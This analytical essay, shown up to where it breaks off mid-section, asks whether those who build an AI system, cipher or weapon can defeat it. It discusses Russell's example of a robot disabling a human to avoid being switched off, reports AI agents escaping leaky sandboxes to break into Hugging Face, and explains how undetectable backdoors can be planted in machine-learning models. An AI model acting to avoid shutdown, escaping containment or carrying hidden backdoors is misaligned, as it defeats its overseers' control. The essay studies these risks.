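# Does the ability to build an AI system confer the ability to defeat it?

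## What would it mean for builders to be able to defeat their own AI?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI systems that write software, search the internet and operate computers with little supervision. Some researchers expect later systems to exceed human abilities at nearly everything, and they disagree about what people could do if such a system acted against them. One answer is the *builder's advantage*, the claim that anyone skilled enough to build a system thereby has, or can soon make, a means of defeating it. For AI, the builder is the developer that trains the model. Critics reply that building a system and defeating it are separate abilities, and that people may have one without the other.

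### The 2019 debate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, stated the claim unusually plainly while he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some animals but no machine needs. Even in the worst case, they wrote, "the robots will remain under our command". Ben Pace preserved the long Facebook argument that followed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

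Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, but a nearby human may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the human intervenes with probability p, and pressing the button carries no penalty. The robot then earns 1 − p on average if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so its best plan includes pressing the button for any p above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Zador answered that a real robot would risk retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built only to keep other robots from killing humans. In the toy problem, pressing the button would then fail with some probability q, and the robot would do better by pressing it only when q is smaller than p. Russell called that solution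 "frankly terrifying" and said that Zador had changed the problem instead of answering it.

The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) lists all five parts of LeCun's own reply. LeCun argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of its objective, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more. Any machine also has a body that people can attack, and a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. Finally, people could build a second machine whose only job is to neutralize the first, and LeCun wrote that it "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources. LeCun based this last point on the claim that specialized machines always beat general ones, which itself needs evidence.

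Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, then raised the possibility of AI clever enough to foil human attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people able to build such systems "can also build similarly-powerful AI systems to set those objective functions", meaning the formulas that score how well a system is doing. He likened the second system to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program, the generator, produces fakes and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing one kind of output over and over. On that account, the second system is useful only while someone keeps improving it alongside the first.

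LeCun's inference also has a gap. The second machine could be "similarly powerful" without its builders being able to set its aims. If they failed to set the first machine's aims, they need some reason to expect to succeed with the second. Bengio read this worry into Russell's remark about the protector robots, which would carry weapons and might have faulty aims themselves. LeCun said that such systems would be more like police than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI, but this doesn't explain how anyone would keep them to that role.

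The two sides also disagreed about how much time builders would have to correct mistakes. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun saw it as a company routinely fixing side effects as they appeared. Bengio worried that stronger agents exploit errors more easily and that each error then does more harm, which leaves less warning.

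In 2019 LeCun also said that nobody had a design for autonomous AI and that the dispute was about "the sex of angels". AI agents have since become ordinary products, but LeCun's position has changed little. In an early-2024 interview with Perrigo, published as *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun described the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI" and again compared the good AI to police or armies. Police do not always win, so the comparison supports a weaker claim than LeCun's 2019 one. Perrigo objected that police have a monopoly on force, which freely available AI would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere.

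After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents should have stayed inside sandboxes, or sealed-off test environments, but these were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, a competent defender could have contained the agents, but OpenAI was not one, even though it had built them. Bengio, by contrast, has become more concerned, and CBS News headed a November 2026 piece on him with the words "We're racing towards huge dangers".

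### Why a developer may not understand its own model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the idea that building an AI gives its builders an advantage over it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, they say it makes no difference whether well-meaning people build it first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They point out that Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, which the operators neglected, while AI engineers have no such manual. In *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, they dismiss the idea of finding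 and exploiting a superintelligence's fatal flaw as "Hollywood logic".

Their case rests largely on how developers make models. A modern model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which start out as random values. The developer chooses an architecture, usually a variety of the transformer, which fixes how the program combines those numbers with its input. Then training begins. The program reads a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and a formula scores the error, L. An algorithm called gradient descent works out how a slight change in each weight would raise or lower L, and it moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers it:

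new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. After an enormous number of steps, the program writes fluently, and further training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Nobody picks the weights by hand or needs to know what any of them does. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and change it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares building an AI system to growing a plant, because the developer sets the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features, or patterns of internal activity that match human concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more, so the researchers may have found only about 3 percent of them. Tools for finding features have since improved,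 but models have also become more capable. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, as writing that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard".

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast today's AI models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say that its engineers could have explained every number in it, and that research on today's models has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding. They acknowledge that they did not calculate this fraction, but the contrast is hard to dispute. They also recall that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. LeCun was among those who signed the statement.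 A partner at the firm later conceded that it was untrue.

All this weakens one of LeCun's arguments from 2019. He expected machines to be easier to control than people because builders could rewrite a machine's objective directly. A trained language model contains no written objective that a developer could edit. The objective is used only during training, as LeCun himself said of the systems of that time, so a developer who wants the model to have different aims has to train it further and test the result.

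Developers' ignorance of how their models work does not by itself show that they would be unable to defeat one. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher whom Quanta Magazine interviewed for *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), also uses the image of a plant, noting that anyone can plant and water a tomato seed without knowing how a tomato plant works. But a gardener who cannot explain the plant can still pull it up. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer in the supplement to their book: "A smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue." This is a prediction about a machine that nobody has yet built, and it needs more support than developers' lack of understanding.

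### Five senses of defeat

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "defeat". LeCun's second machine fights the first, his virus kills it, and his objective-setting AI corrects it before any fight begins. These call for different abilities, and a builder might have some of them and lack the rest. It helps to separate five things that a person could mean by defeating an AI system:

- To *outplay* it is to do better than the system at its own task, as a person would by winning a chess match against a chess program.
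- To *break* it with chosen inputs is to find something that makes it fail when it reads or sees it. A "jailbreak", for example, is a wording that gets a model to supply instructions its developer trained it to refuse.
- To *recognize* it is to identify its output or its hidden aims. The makers of Grover, a 2019 program that writes fake news articles, presented it as the best detector of its own writing.
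- To *stop* it is to end its running, for instance by cutting the power to the computers that hold it.
- To *shield* its targets is to leave the system running and make its actions harmless. A software company does this when it repairs a flaw before an AI hacker can use it.

A *countermeasure* is any tool or practice that achieves one of these.

Deep Blue shows that understanding an AI, outperforming it and being able to shut it down are different abilities. Its engineers knew what every number in the program meant, but none of them could have beaten it over a match. They could have ended the game by switching off the computer, as could anyone else with access to the room, even without understanding the program. If someone had copied the program to computers around the world, the engineers would have understood it just as well but could no longer have shut it down that way.

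### What a builder has that others lack

A builder may know how the system works, which could help in developing a countermeasure. Deep Blue's engineers had this knowledge, but the developers of language models mostly lack it.

Another is *white-box access*, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a model that answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked at which parts of the model were most active and found associations with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Transluce had not built the model, which was Llama 3.1 from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time. Llama 3.1 is an *open-weight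 model*, meaning that anyone can download its weights. So builders have exclusive white-box access only while they keep the weights private.

A builder also has a head start, since it can study a model before anyone else has one like it. Amodei wants the United States to use such a lead, and argues that being one or two years ahead of China could determine whether tools for inspecting models work by the time the most powerful models arrive.

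The remaining asset is control over where copies run. A developer that keeps its model in its own data centers can withdraw it from every customer at once, but loses that ability once it publishes the weights.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who defend the builder's advantage may be defending any of three claims, and evidence that refutes one can leave another intact. When LeCun writes that the second machine "will win every time", he is saying that building *entails* defeating. A single builder who cannot defeat its own system, in whichever sense of defeat is meant, refutes this claim. Deep Blue, which its builders could not beat at chess, refutes it if defeating means outplaying, but not if defeating means stopping. A counterexample for stopping would have to be a system that its builder tried to shut down and could not.

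A more cautious claim is that building a system makes someone *more likely* to be able to defeat it. Testing this requires comparing builders with other people who face the same system, because some attacks are easy for everybody to resist. How easy an attack is to resist depends on the *offense-defense balance*, the ratio D/A, where A is the resources the attacker uses and D is the resources a defender needs to cancel the effect. LeCun's proviso about similar computing resources in effect assumes that this ratio, measured in computing, is no higher than about 1. At a ratio of one tenth, any reasonably well-resourced defender would cope, and having built the system would hardly matter. At a ratio of 10, a builder with the same resources as the attacker would lose despite its expertise. If building the system confers a real advantage, D will be lower for the builder than for everyone else.

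There is some reason to expect a link between being able to build an AI and being able to defeat it. If checking work is easier than producing it, people who can produce an AI should be well placed to check it. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, accepts that "verification is generally easier than generation" but adds that it is still very hard. Training also weakens the link, since it lets developers produce systems that they could never have written by hand. Under the heading "AI safety will not be solved on its own," *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes and rejects the hope, held by others, that safety will improve by itself as AI systems do because it is one more thing they can be good at.

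The most modest claim is that builders will find a way to defeat their AI *before anyone else*. Their head start also makes this the easiest claim to believe, but even the first countermeasure could come too late. Amodei expected that within five to ten years inspection tools would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, and thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A further difficulty arises if the builder is the source of the danger. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, replies to a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, develops superhuman AI. Buterin looked partly to defensive tools to keep people safe. One commenter objected that nobody would be able to build some of these tools until 2028, and that by then OpenBrain and its AI might already be undermining anyone who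 tried.

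## Can designers break their own ciphers, and can they plant a secret way in?

Cryptography has the longest record of builders trying to judge their own work. A cipher uses a secret number, the key, to scramble a message so that only people with the key can read it. The builder is the cipher's designer, and defeating a cryptographic system almost always means breaking it, by reading messages or forging signatures without the key. Designers have good reason to look for a break before they publish, since other people will certainly look afterwards. If being able to build a cipher meant being able to break it, later attacks would seldom surprise its designers.

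### Why designers miss their own mistakes

In a 1998 essay, *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, amateur or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying, and Schneier thought that designers could find out whether they had succeeded only by letting the best cryptographers try. Charles Babbage had complained in 1864 that people with a little knowledge of codes were sure they could invent an unbreakable one.

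A designer who thinks of an attack changes the cipher to stop it, so the finished version contains only the weaknesses the designer failed to think of. Other people start with different ideas and may quickly see a weakness the designer has overlooked for years.

Cryptographers also deny the designer any advantage from secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures a complete description of it, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change its keys in minutes, but replacing a cipher takes much longer. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is now standard practice, and it makes cryptography an unusually clean test of whether building a system helps someone defeat it. Because the designer publishes the whole mechanism and the users choose the keys, the designer's only advantages over an outsider are a head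 start and the experience of having built the cipher.

### How often outsiders broke published designs

The best test of Schneier's remark began in 2016, when NIST, the US standards body, asked cryptographers for new systems that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography on the internet, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. NIST posted 69 complete submissions in 2017. Bernstein (2023) reviewed the published attacks on all of them in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*.

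Bernstein counted a submission as broken only if published work had shown its smallest proposed version to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher that NIST estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations to crack by trying keys. He treated unclear cases as unbroken. By November 2023, attackers had broken 33 of the 69 submissions. They broke 21 during the first round of review, which ended in January 2019, and 12 of the remaining 48 after that.

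NIST kept 28 of the original submissions for its second round, and attackers later broke 10 of those. Bernstein calculated that a random choice of 28 from the 48 survivors would have had less than a 1 percent chance of doing so badly. The calculation treats the failures as independent, although one paper broke four related submissions together, and NIST's choices may have attracted more attackers. Bernstein is not neutral, since he designed competing systems and has quarrelled with NIST for years, but the paper lists the attack behind each entry, so anyone can check the count.

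Two of the failures came more than a decade after the underlying designs were published. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, in 2005. It was a finalist in NIST's competition when Ward Beullens broke it in 2022, with an attack that took an average of 53 hours to recover a secret key on an ordinary laptop. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE a few months later, weeks after NIST had advanced it to the fourth round. SIKE grew out of a 2011 proposal in which two people agree on a key by taking secret routes between mathematical objects called elliptic curves. To make the routes meet, each person also had to reveal where their route sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined this extra information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the proposal, and reconstructed the secret route in about ten minutes on a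 single processor core.

Many of the successful attackers had designed submissions of their own. Beullens, who helped to break Rainbow, was one of the designers of LUOV, another signature scheme. Ding, a designer of Rainbow, worked with three colleagues to forge a LUOV signature in under 210 minutes. Neither man had found the flaw in his own scheme. Experience in designing ciphers evidently helps people to break them, but having designed a particular cipher seems to help little in breaking that one.

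There was at least one exception. Philippe Gaborit had helped to design LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, and he and seven others wrote the paper that broke all four. So designers can find serious flaws in their own work, though in this case it took over two years and several outside collaborators. The count also omits every draft that a designer broke in private and never submitted, so it doesn't show how often designers defeat their own systems. It does show that a designer's failure to break a system is weak evidence of its security, since these designers presumably all believed that their submissions were secure, and nearly half were wrong.

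Designs that survive can also turn out weaker than their designers estimated. Several of NIST's chosen standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain hidden short distances are hard to find. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), also by Bernstein, cites a 2010 proposal's estimate that breaking a 256-dimensional system would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many papers each lowered that estimate a little, until the designers of a successor, FrodoKEM, had to use far more dimensions.

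### What the designers of DES knew

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, is the best historical case for the other side. IBM designed it in the early 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government ones. The US government adopted it in 1977. DES was built around eight substitution tables, called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the NSA explained how they had chosen the entries, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

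In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful way of attacking ciphers of this type. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has both encrypted under the same unknown key, and compares the results. Output differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. Biham and Shamir broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted the method surprisingly well. Their best attack on the full version needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, too many to be practical, and small changes to the S-boxes made the cipher much weaker.

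Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained this in a 1994 paper, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. An S-box takes in six bits and puts out four. For any difference between two inputs there are 32 possible pairs, and the designers allowed at most eight of them to produce the same output difference. An attacker therefore has at most a one in four chance of predicting the output difference when an S-box's inputs differ. An attack that has to get through ten such boxes works for roughly (1/4)¹⁰ of message pairs, about one in a million, so it needs a very large number of them. IBM kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publishing the design rules would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

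The designers of DES knew of an attack some 15 years before the public did. They strengthened the cipher against it before release, and the better they did this, the less able they were to break DES themselves. Their secret was therefore useful mainly against other people's ciphers. It also helped them protect DES only from the attack they knew. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different method, linear cryptanalysis, which the S-boxes had not been designed to resist and which needed about 2⁴³ messages with known contents. DES was finally defeated because its key was only 56 bits long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two outside critics, had complained about the key length in 1977, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

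### One-way functions and trapdoors

A designer can get around all this by building in a secret weakness. The explanation starts with a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to undo, even for the mathematician who proposes it. The usual example is multiplying two large prime numbers. A computer multiplies them instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover two well-chosen primes of 300 digits each from their product in any reasonable time.

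A *trapdoor* function has the same property with one exception: a secret makes it easy to undo. RSA, a public-key system from 1977, works this way. Take the primes 11 and 23, whose product is 253, and publish 253 along with the instruction to cube the message and keep the remainder after dividing by 253. To send the number 7, someone computes

7³ = 343 = 253 + 90

and sends 90. Getting from 90 back to 7 requires a number that reverses the cubing. Whoever knows the primes can work it out from (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. They need a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when they multiply it by 3 and divide by 220, and 147 does, since 3 × 147 = 441 = 2 × 220 + 1. Raising 90 to the power 147 and taking the remainder after division by 253 gives 7 again. With numbers this small anyone could factor 253 and do the same. At full size, only the person who picked the primes can.

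Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, but that doesn't let them read other people's messages, because each user picks new secret primes. A designer can get a private way in only by choosing a secret that every user has to depend on.

Even the security of an honestly designed trapdoor function is a conjecture. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the assumptions behind public-key encryption as shaky. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that only a handful of known mathematical structures provide a trapdoor, and that too few people have studied them to be certain that no good attack remains to be found.

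### The Dual_EC generator

Dual_EC shows how the designer of a random number generator could keep a trapdoor into its users' communications. The NSA had promoted the generator, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding points on such a curve, so it is possible to multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. This is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Dual_EC keeps a secret number, s. At each step it computes the point sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, and then takes the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

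d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

An eavesdropper who knows d can predict all of the generator's later output from a small sample, which would otherwise be infeasible. The generator leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities, multiplies each resulting point by d, and checks which candidate predicts the next output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but they could not tell whether anyone had d. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC. NIST withdrew its support for the generator in 2014. The NSA has never publicly acknowledged knowing d.

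*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, reconstructs how intruders compromised firewalls made by Juniper Networks. Juniper used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, but with a Q of its own. It meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers, but because of a programming error the second generator never ran. In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another point, presumably one for which they knew the matching d. They needed to change almost nothing else. By the time Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code, the intruders had for about three years been able to decrypt the private network traffic passing through the affected firewalls.

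This did not help whoever had written the standard, because a d that matched the original Q was useless against the new one. The ability to defeat the firewalls passed to whoever had last changed Q. Secretly held software exploits can also leak to other people, but here the intruders did not need to steal the original secret. A planted trapdoor lets its builder defeat the system as long as the builder also controls what goes into the product.

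### Hidden keys in machine-learning models

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a developer can also plant a secret way into some kinds of AI model. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on every test the bank can devise, but with a secret key, the contractor can slightly alter any application so that the program reverses its decision.

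One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The contractor trains an ordinary model and adds a small circuit that reads the least significant digits of each application, treating some of them as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit flips the model's decision. Otherwise the decision stands. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered model behaves differently from the original, and seeing some of the contractor's doctored applications would not help it make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, because cryptographers know how to build signature schemes from any one-way function. The guarantee applies to a bank that can submit applications but can't look inside the program.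 An engineer who could look inside might notice the extra circuit.

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a construction that survives a full inspection. It works for random Fourier features, an older and simpler method than the one behind language models. The program turns each application into a long list of wave values, each of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the application, written as a list of numbers, and g and b are random. Training then finds how much weight to give each wave. A dishonest contractor carries out the training exactly as promised, but rigs the random choice of g. Every g now has a hidden relationship to one secret direction, such that moving x a certain distance in that direction shifts each wave by about half a cycle, give or take whole cycles. A cosine changes sign when it shifts by half a cycle, so all the values change sign together, and so does the total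 score that decides the loan.

The bank may examine all the weights and the training data and still see nothing wrong. Telling the rigged numbers from truly random ones would require an efficient solution to a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve. An auditor therefore can't certify that a model of this kind is free of backdoors, however much access the developer grants. The bank might still be able to protect itself, because in 2024 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that for some restricted kinds of task a client can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it.

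An honest developer does not get a hidden key by accident. In both constructions, the contractor creates the secret first and arranges the model around it, which ordinary training does not do. The developer may have a record of the weights' random starting values, but these have no hidden relationship to any secret direction, so knowing them offers no shortcut. The finished model will still fail on some inputs, and the developer has to search for them like anyone else with a copy of the weights.

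A developer could plant a backdoor with a secret key as insurance against its own model, much as some developers use such keys to watermark their models' output. The 2022 theorem gives only limited support for this idea. It shows how to reverse a classifier's decision, which is very different from stopping an agent that is already running on someone else's computers. The keyholder also has to get the altered input to the model, and in the signature version, rounding off the last few digits of each input would disable the backdoor. Anyone who stole the key would have the same power as the developer.

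### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Cryptographers now face AI attackers as well as human ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and two of its designers, Léo Ducas and Eamonn Postlethwaite, had each helped to break a submission to the earlier competition. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, and Claude found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person supervising Claude was not an expert on lattices. The attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack,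 but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and HAWK's main attraction was its compactness.

Green observed that the attack applied known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The designers had those tools too, just as SIKE's designers could have used Kani's theorem.

Claude also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, which has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical. The model took about a week to find the method, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed almost a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. CeSIA's rule that verification is generally easier than generation held for HAWK, where anyone can run the code and see whether a key comes out, but not for the AES attack, which nobody can run.

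On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the structured lattices that NIST's new standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks to break the standards themselves. Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind the hidden-direction backdoor relies on, so that theorem's main assumption has not been refuted.

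Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The reason became clearer on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, working separately, had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. The companies say the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

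The companies have not named the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used almost everywhere, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, was more pessimistic and advised assuming that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Either way, these systems are decades old, and neither their designers nor the generations of cryptographers who studied them had published these weaknesses.

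Some of the public debate has been about whether AI companies should look for such flaws at all. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), written the day before the joint statement, argues that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully but should not slow the research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. Still, two companies had just found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could very likely do the same.

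Finding a flaw first gives defenders time, but they need it to replace the cipher in an enormous number of devices and programs. In this case they already have a replacement, from a competition NIST began ten years earlier for a different reason. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA also wants operators to build systems that let them swap algorithms quickly.

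One precaution is to use an old and a new system together, so that an attacker has to break both. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog recommended keeping elliptic curves alongside the new lattice systems in case the lattice systems failed. By December, elliptic curves looked like the weaker part. Using both would have protected people without anyone having to predict which would fail first.

It would not protect messages already sent using only the older systems, because replacing a cipher does not change any copies that adversaries have stored. In its announcement, which Tsai also quotes, the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can.

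## Have the makers of new weapons held the defense against them?

A country that builds a new weapon must expect that an enemy may copy it, so it has even more reason than a cipher designer to look for a defense. Past weapons can be compared by whether the builder had a countermeasure when the weapon was first used, who eventually produced one, how long that took, and what made it possible. Here, the builder is the country whose engineers made the weapon work, and defeating the weapon usually means shielding people or equipment from its effects.

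### Radar-jamming foil

In the Second World War, engineers in Britain and Germany separately discovered that aircraft could blind a radar by dropping strips of metal foil. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long. Germany's Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and helped guide night fighters, worked at about 560 million cycles per second. Radio waves travel 300 million meters in a second, so the wavelength was

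300 ÷ 560 ≈ 0.54 meters

and the best strip was about 27 centimeters long. A bundle of a couple of thousand strips, drifting slowly down, gave an echo much like a bomber's.

The British had their foil, called Window, ready in the spring of 1942 but held it back for more than a year, mainly because it would work just as well against their own radar and they had no defense against it. German engineers had tested the same idea, but Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, suppressed the work for fear the British would learn of it. Japanese naval aircraft were dropping their own version by mid-1943.

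The people who built radar knew how to defeat it. The British scientist R. V. Jones suggested using foil to create false echoes in 1937, before Britain had finished its first chain of radar stations. But neither British nor German engineers could yet protect a radar from this method, which the British called Window. Britain finally used it in July 1943, when it expected better radar for its night fighters and Germany had few bombers left to retaliate with. On the first night, over Hamburg, the British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city.

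The Germans then had to develop a defense themselves. They sent up more fighters without radar, whose pilots looked for bombers in the light of searchlights and fires. Within weeks, engineers had modified some Würzburg sets to distinguish fast-moving aircraft from drifting foil by the slight frequency shift that motion causes in an echo. By early 1944 many night fighters carried a new radar with a wavelength of more than three meters, which the short foil strips hardly affected. Britain could not cut foil to match that wavelength until July, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake and the British captured a working set.

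### The magnetic mine

Britain built the first magnetic mines and laid them off the Belgian coast in 1918, but the Royal Navy still had no working way to clear them when Germany began laying its own around Britain in September 1939. A magnetic mine explodes when it detects the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. British minesweepers dragged wires to cut the cables of floating mines, but the magnetic mines lay on the seabed and had no cables. In November, mines sank more than two dozen merchant ships, and one crippled the new cruiser HMS Belfast.

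British engineers understood the principle well but didn't know the details of the German trigger, including how large a change in the magnetic field set it off and in which direction. On November 22 a German aircraft dropped a mine onto mudflats in the Thames estuary, and the next day John Ouvry and a small naval team took it apart. Once scientists had the trigger, they could design two defenses. One was *degaussing*, in which a cable around the hull carries a current whose magnetic field offsets most of the ship's own. The other used a pair of vessels towing long electric cables, which sent pulses of current through the sea to set off mines at a safe distance.

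The British had countermeasures to magnetic mines in use by the spring of 1940, about six months after Germany first laid such mines and 22 years after Britain did. Examining a German mine helped the British much more than having built their own.

Germany later developed a mine that responded to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. German commanders held this one back because they could not sweep it and feared that Britain would copy it. Both countries had reasoned similarly about foil. Germany laid the mine off Normandy after the Allied landings in June 1944. The Allies soon recovered examples, but this time taking one apart did not give them a good way to sweep the mines. Ships had to move slowly through suspect waters to reduce the pressure change.

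### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, made the first nerve agent, tabun, in December 1936. Weeks later, a small spill left him and an assistant with shrunken pupils and shortness of breath. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that clears away acetylcholine, the chemical nerves use to make muscles contract. Muscles then seize up, the lungs fill with fluid, and the victim suffocates.

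Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun but never used it in battle. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a director of the company that made it, told Hitler that the Allies probably had similar agents, but they had none. Germany also had too few gas masks for its civilians. Historians disagree about how much the warning and the mask shortage each influenced the decision not to use tabun.

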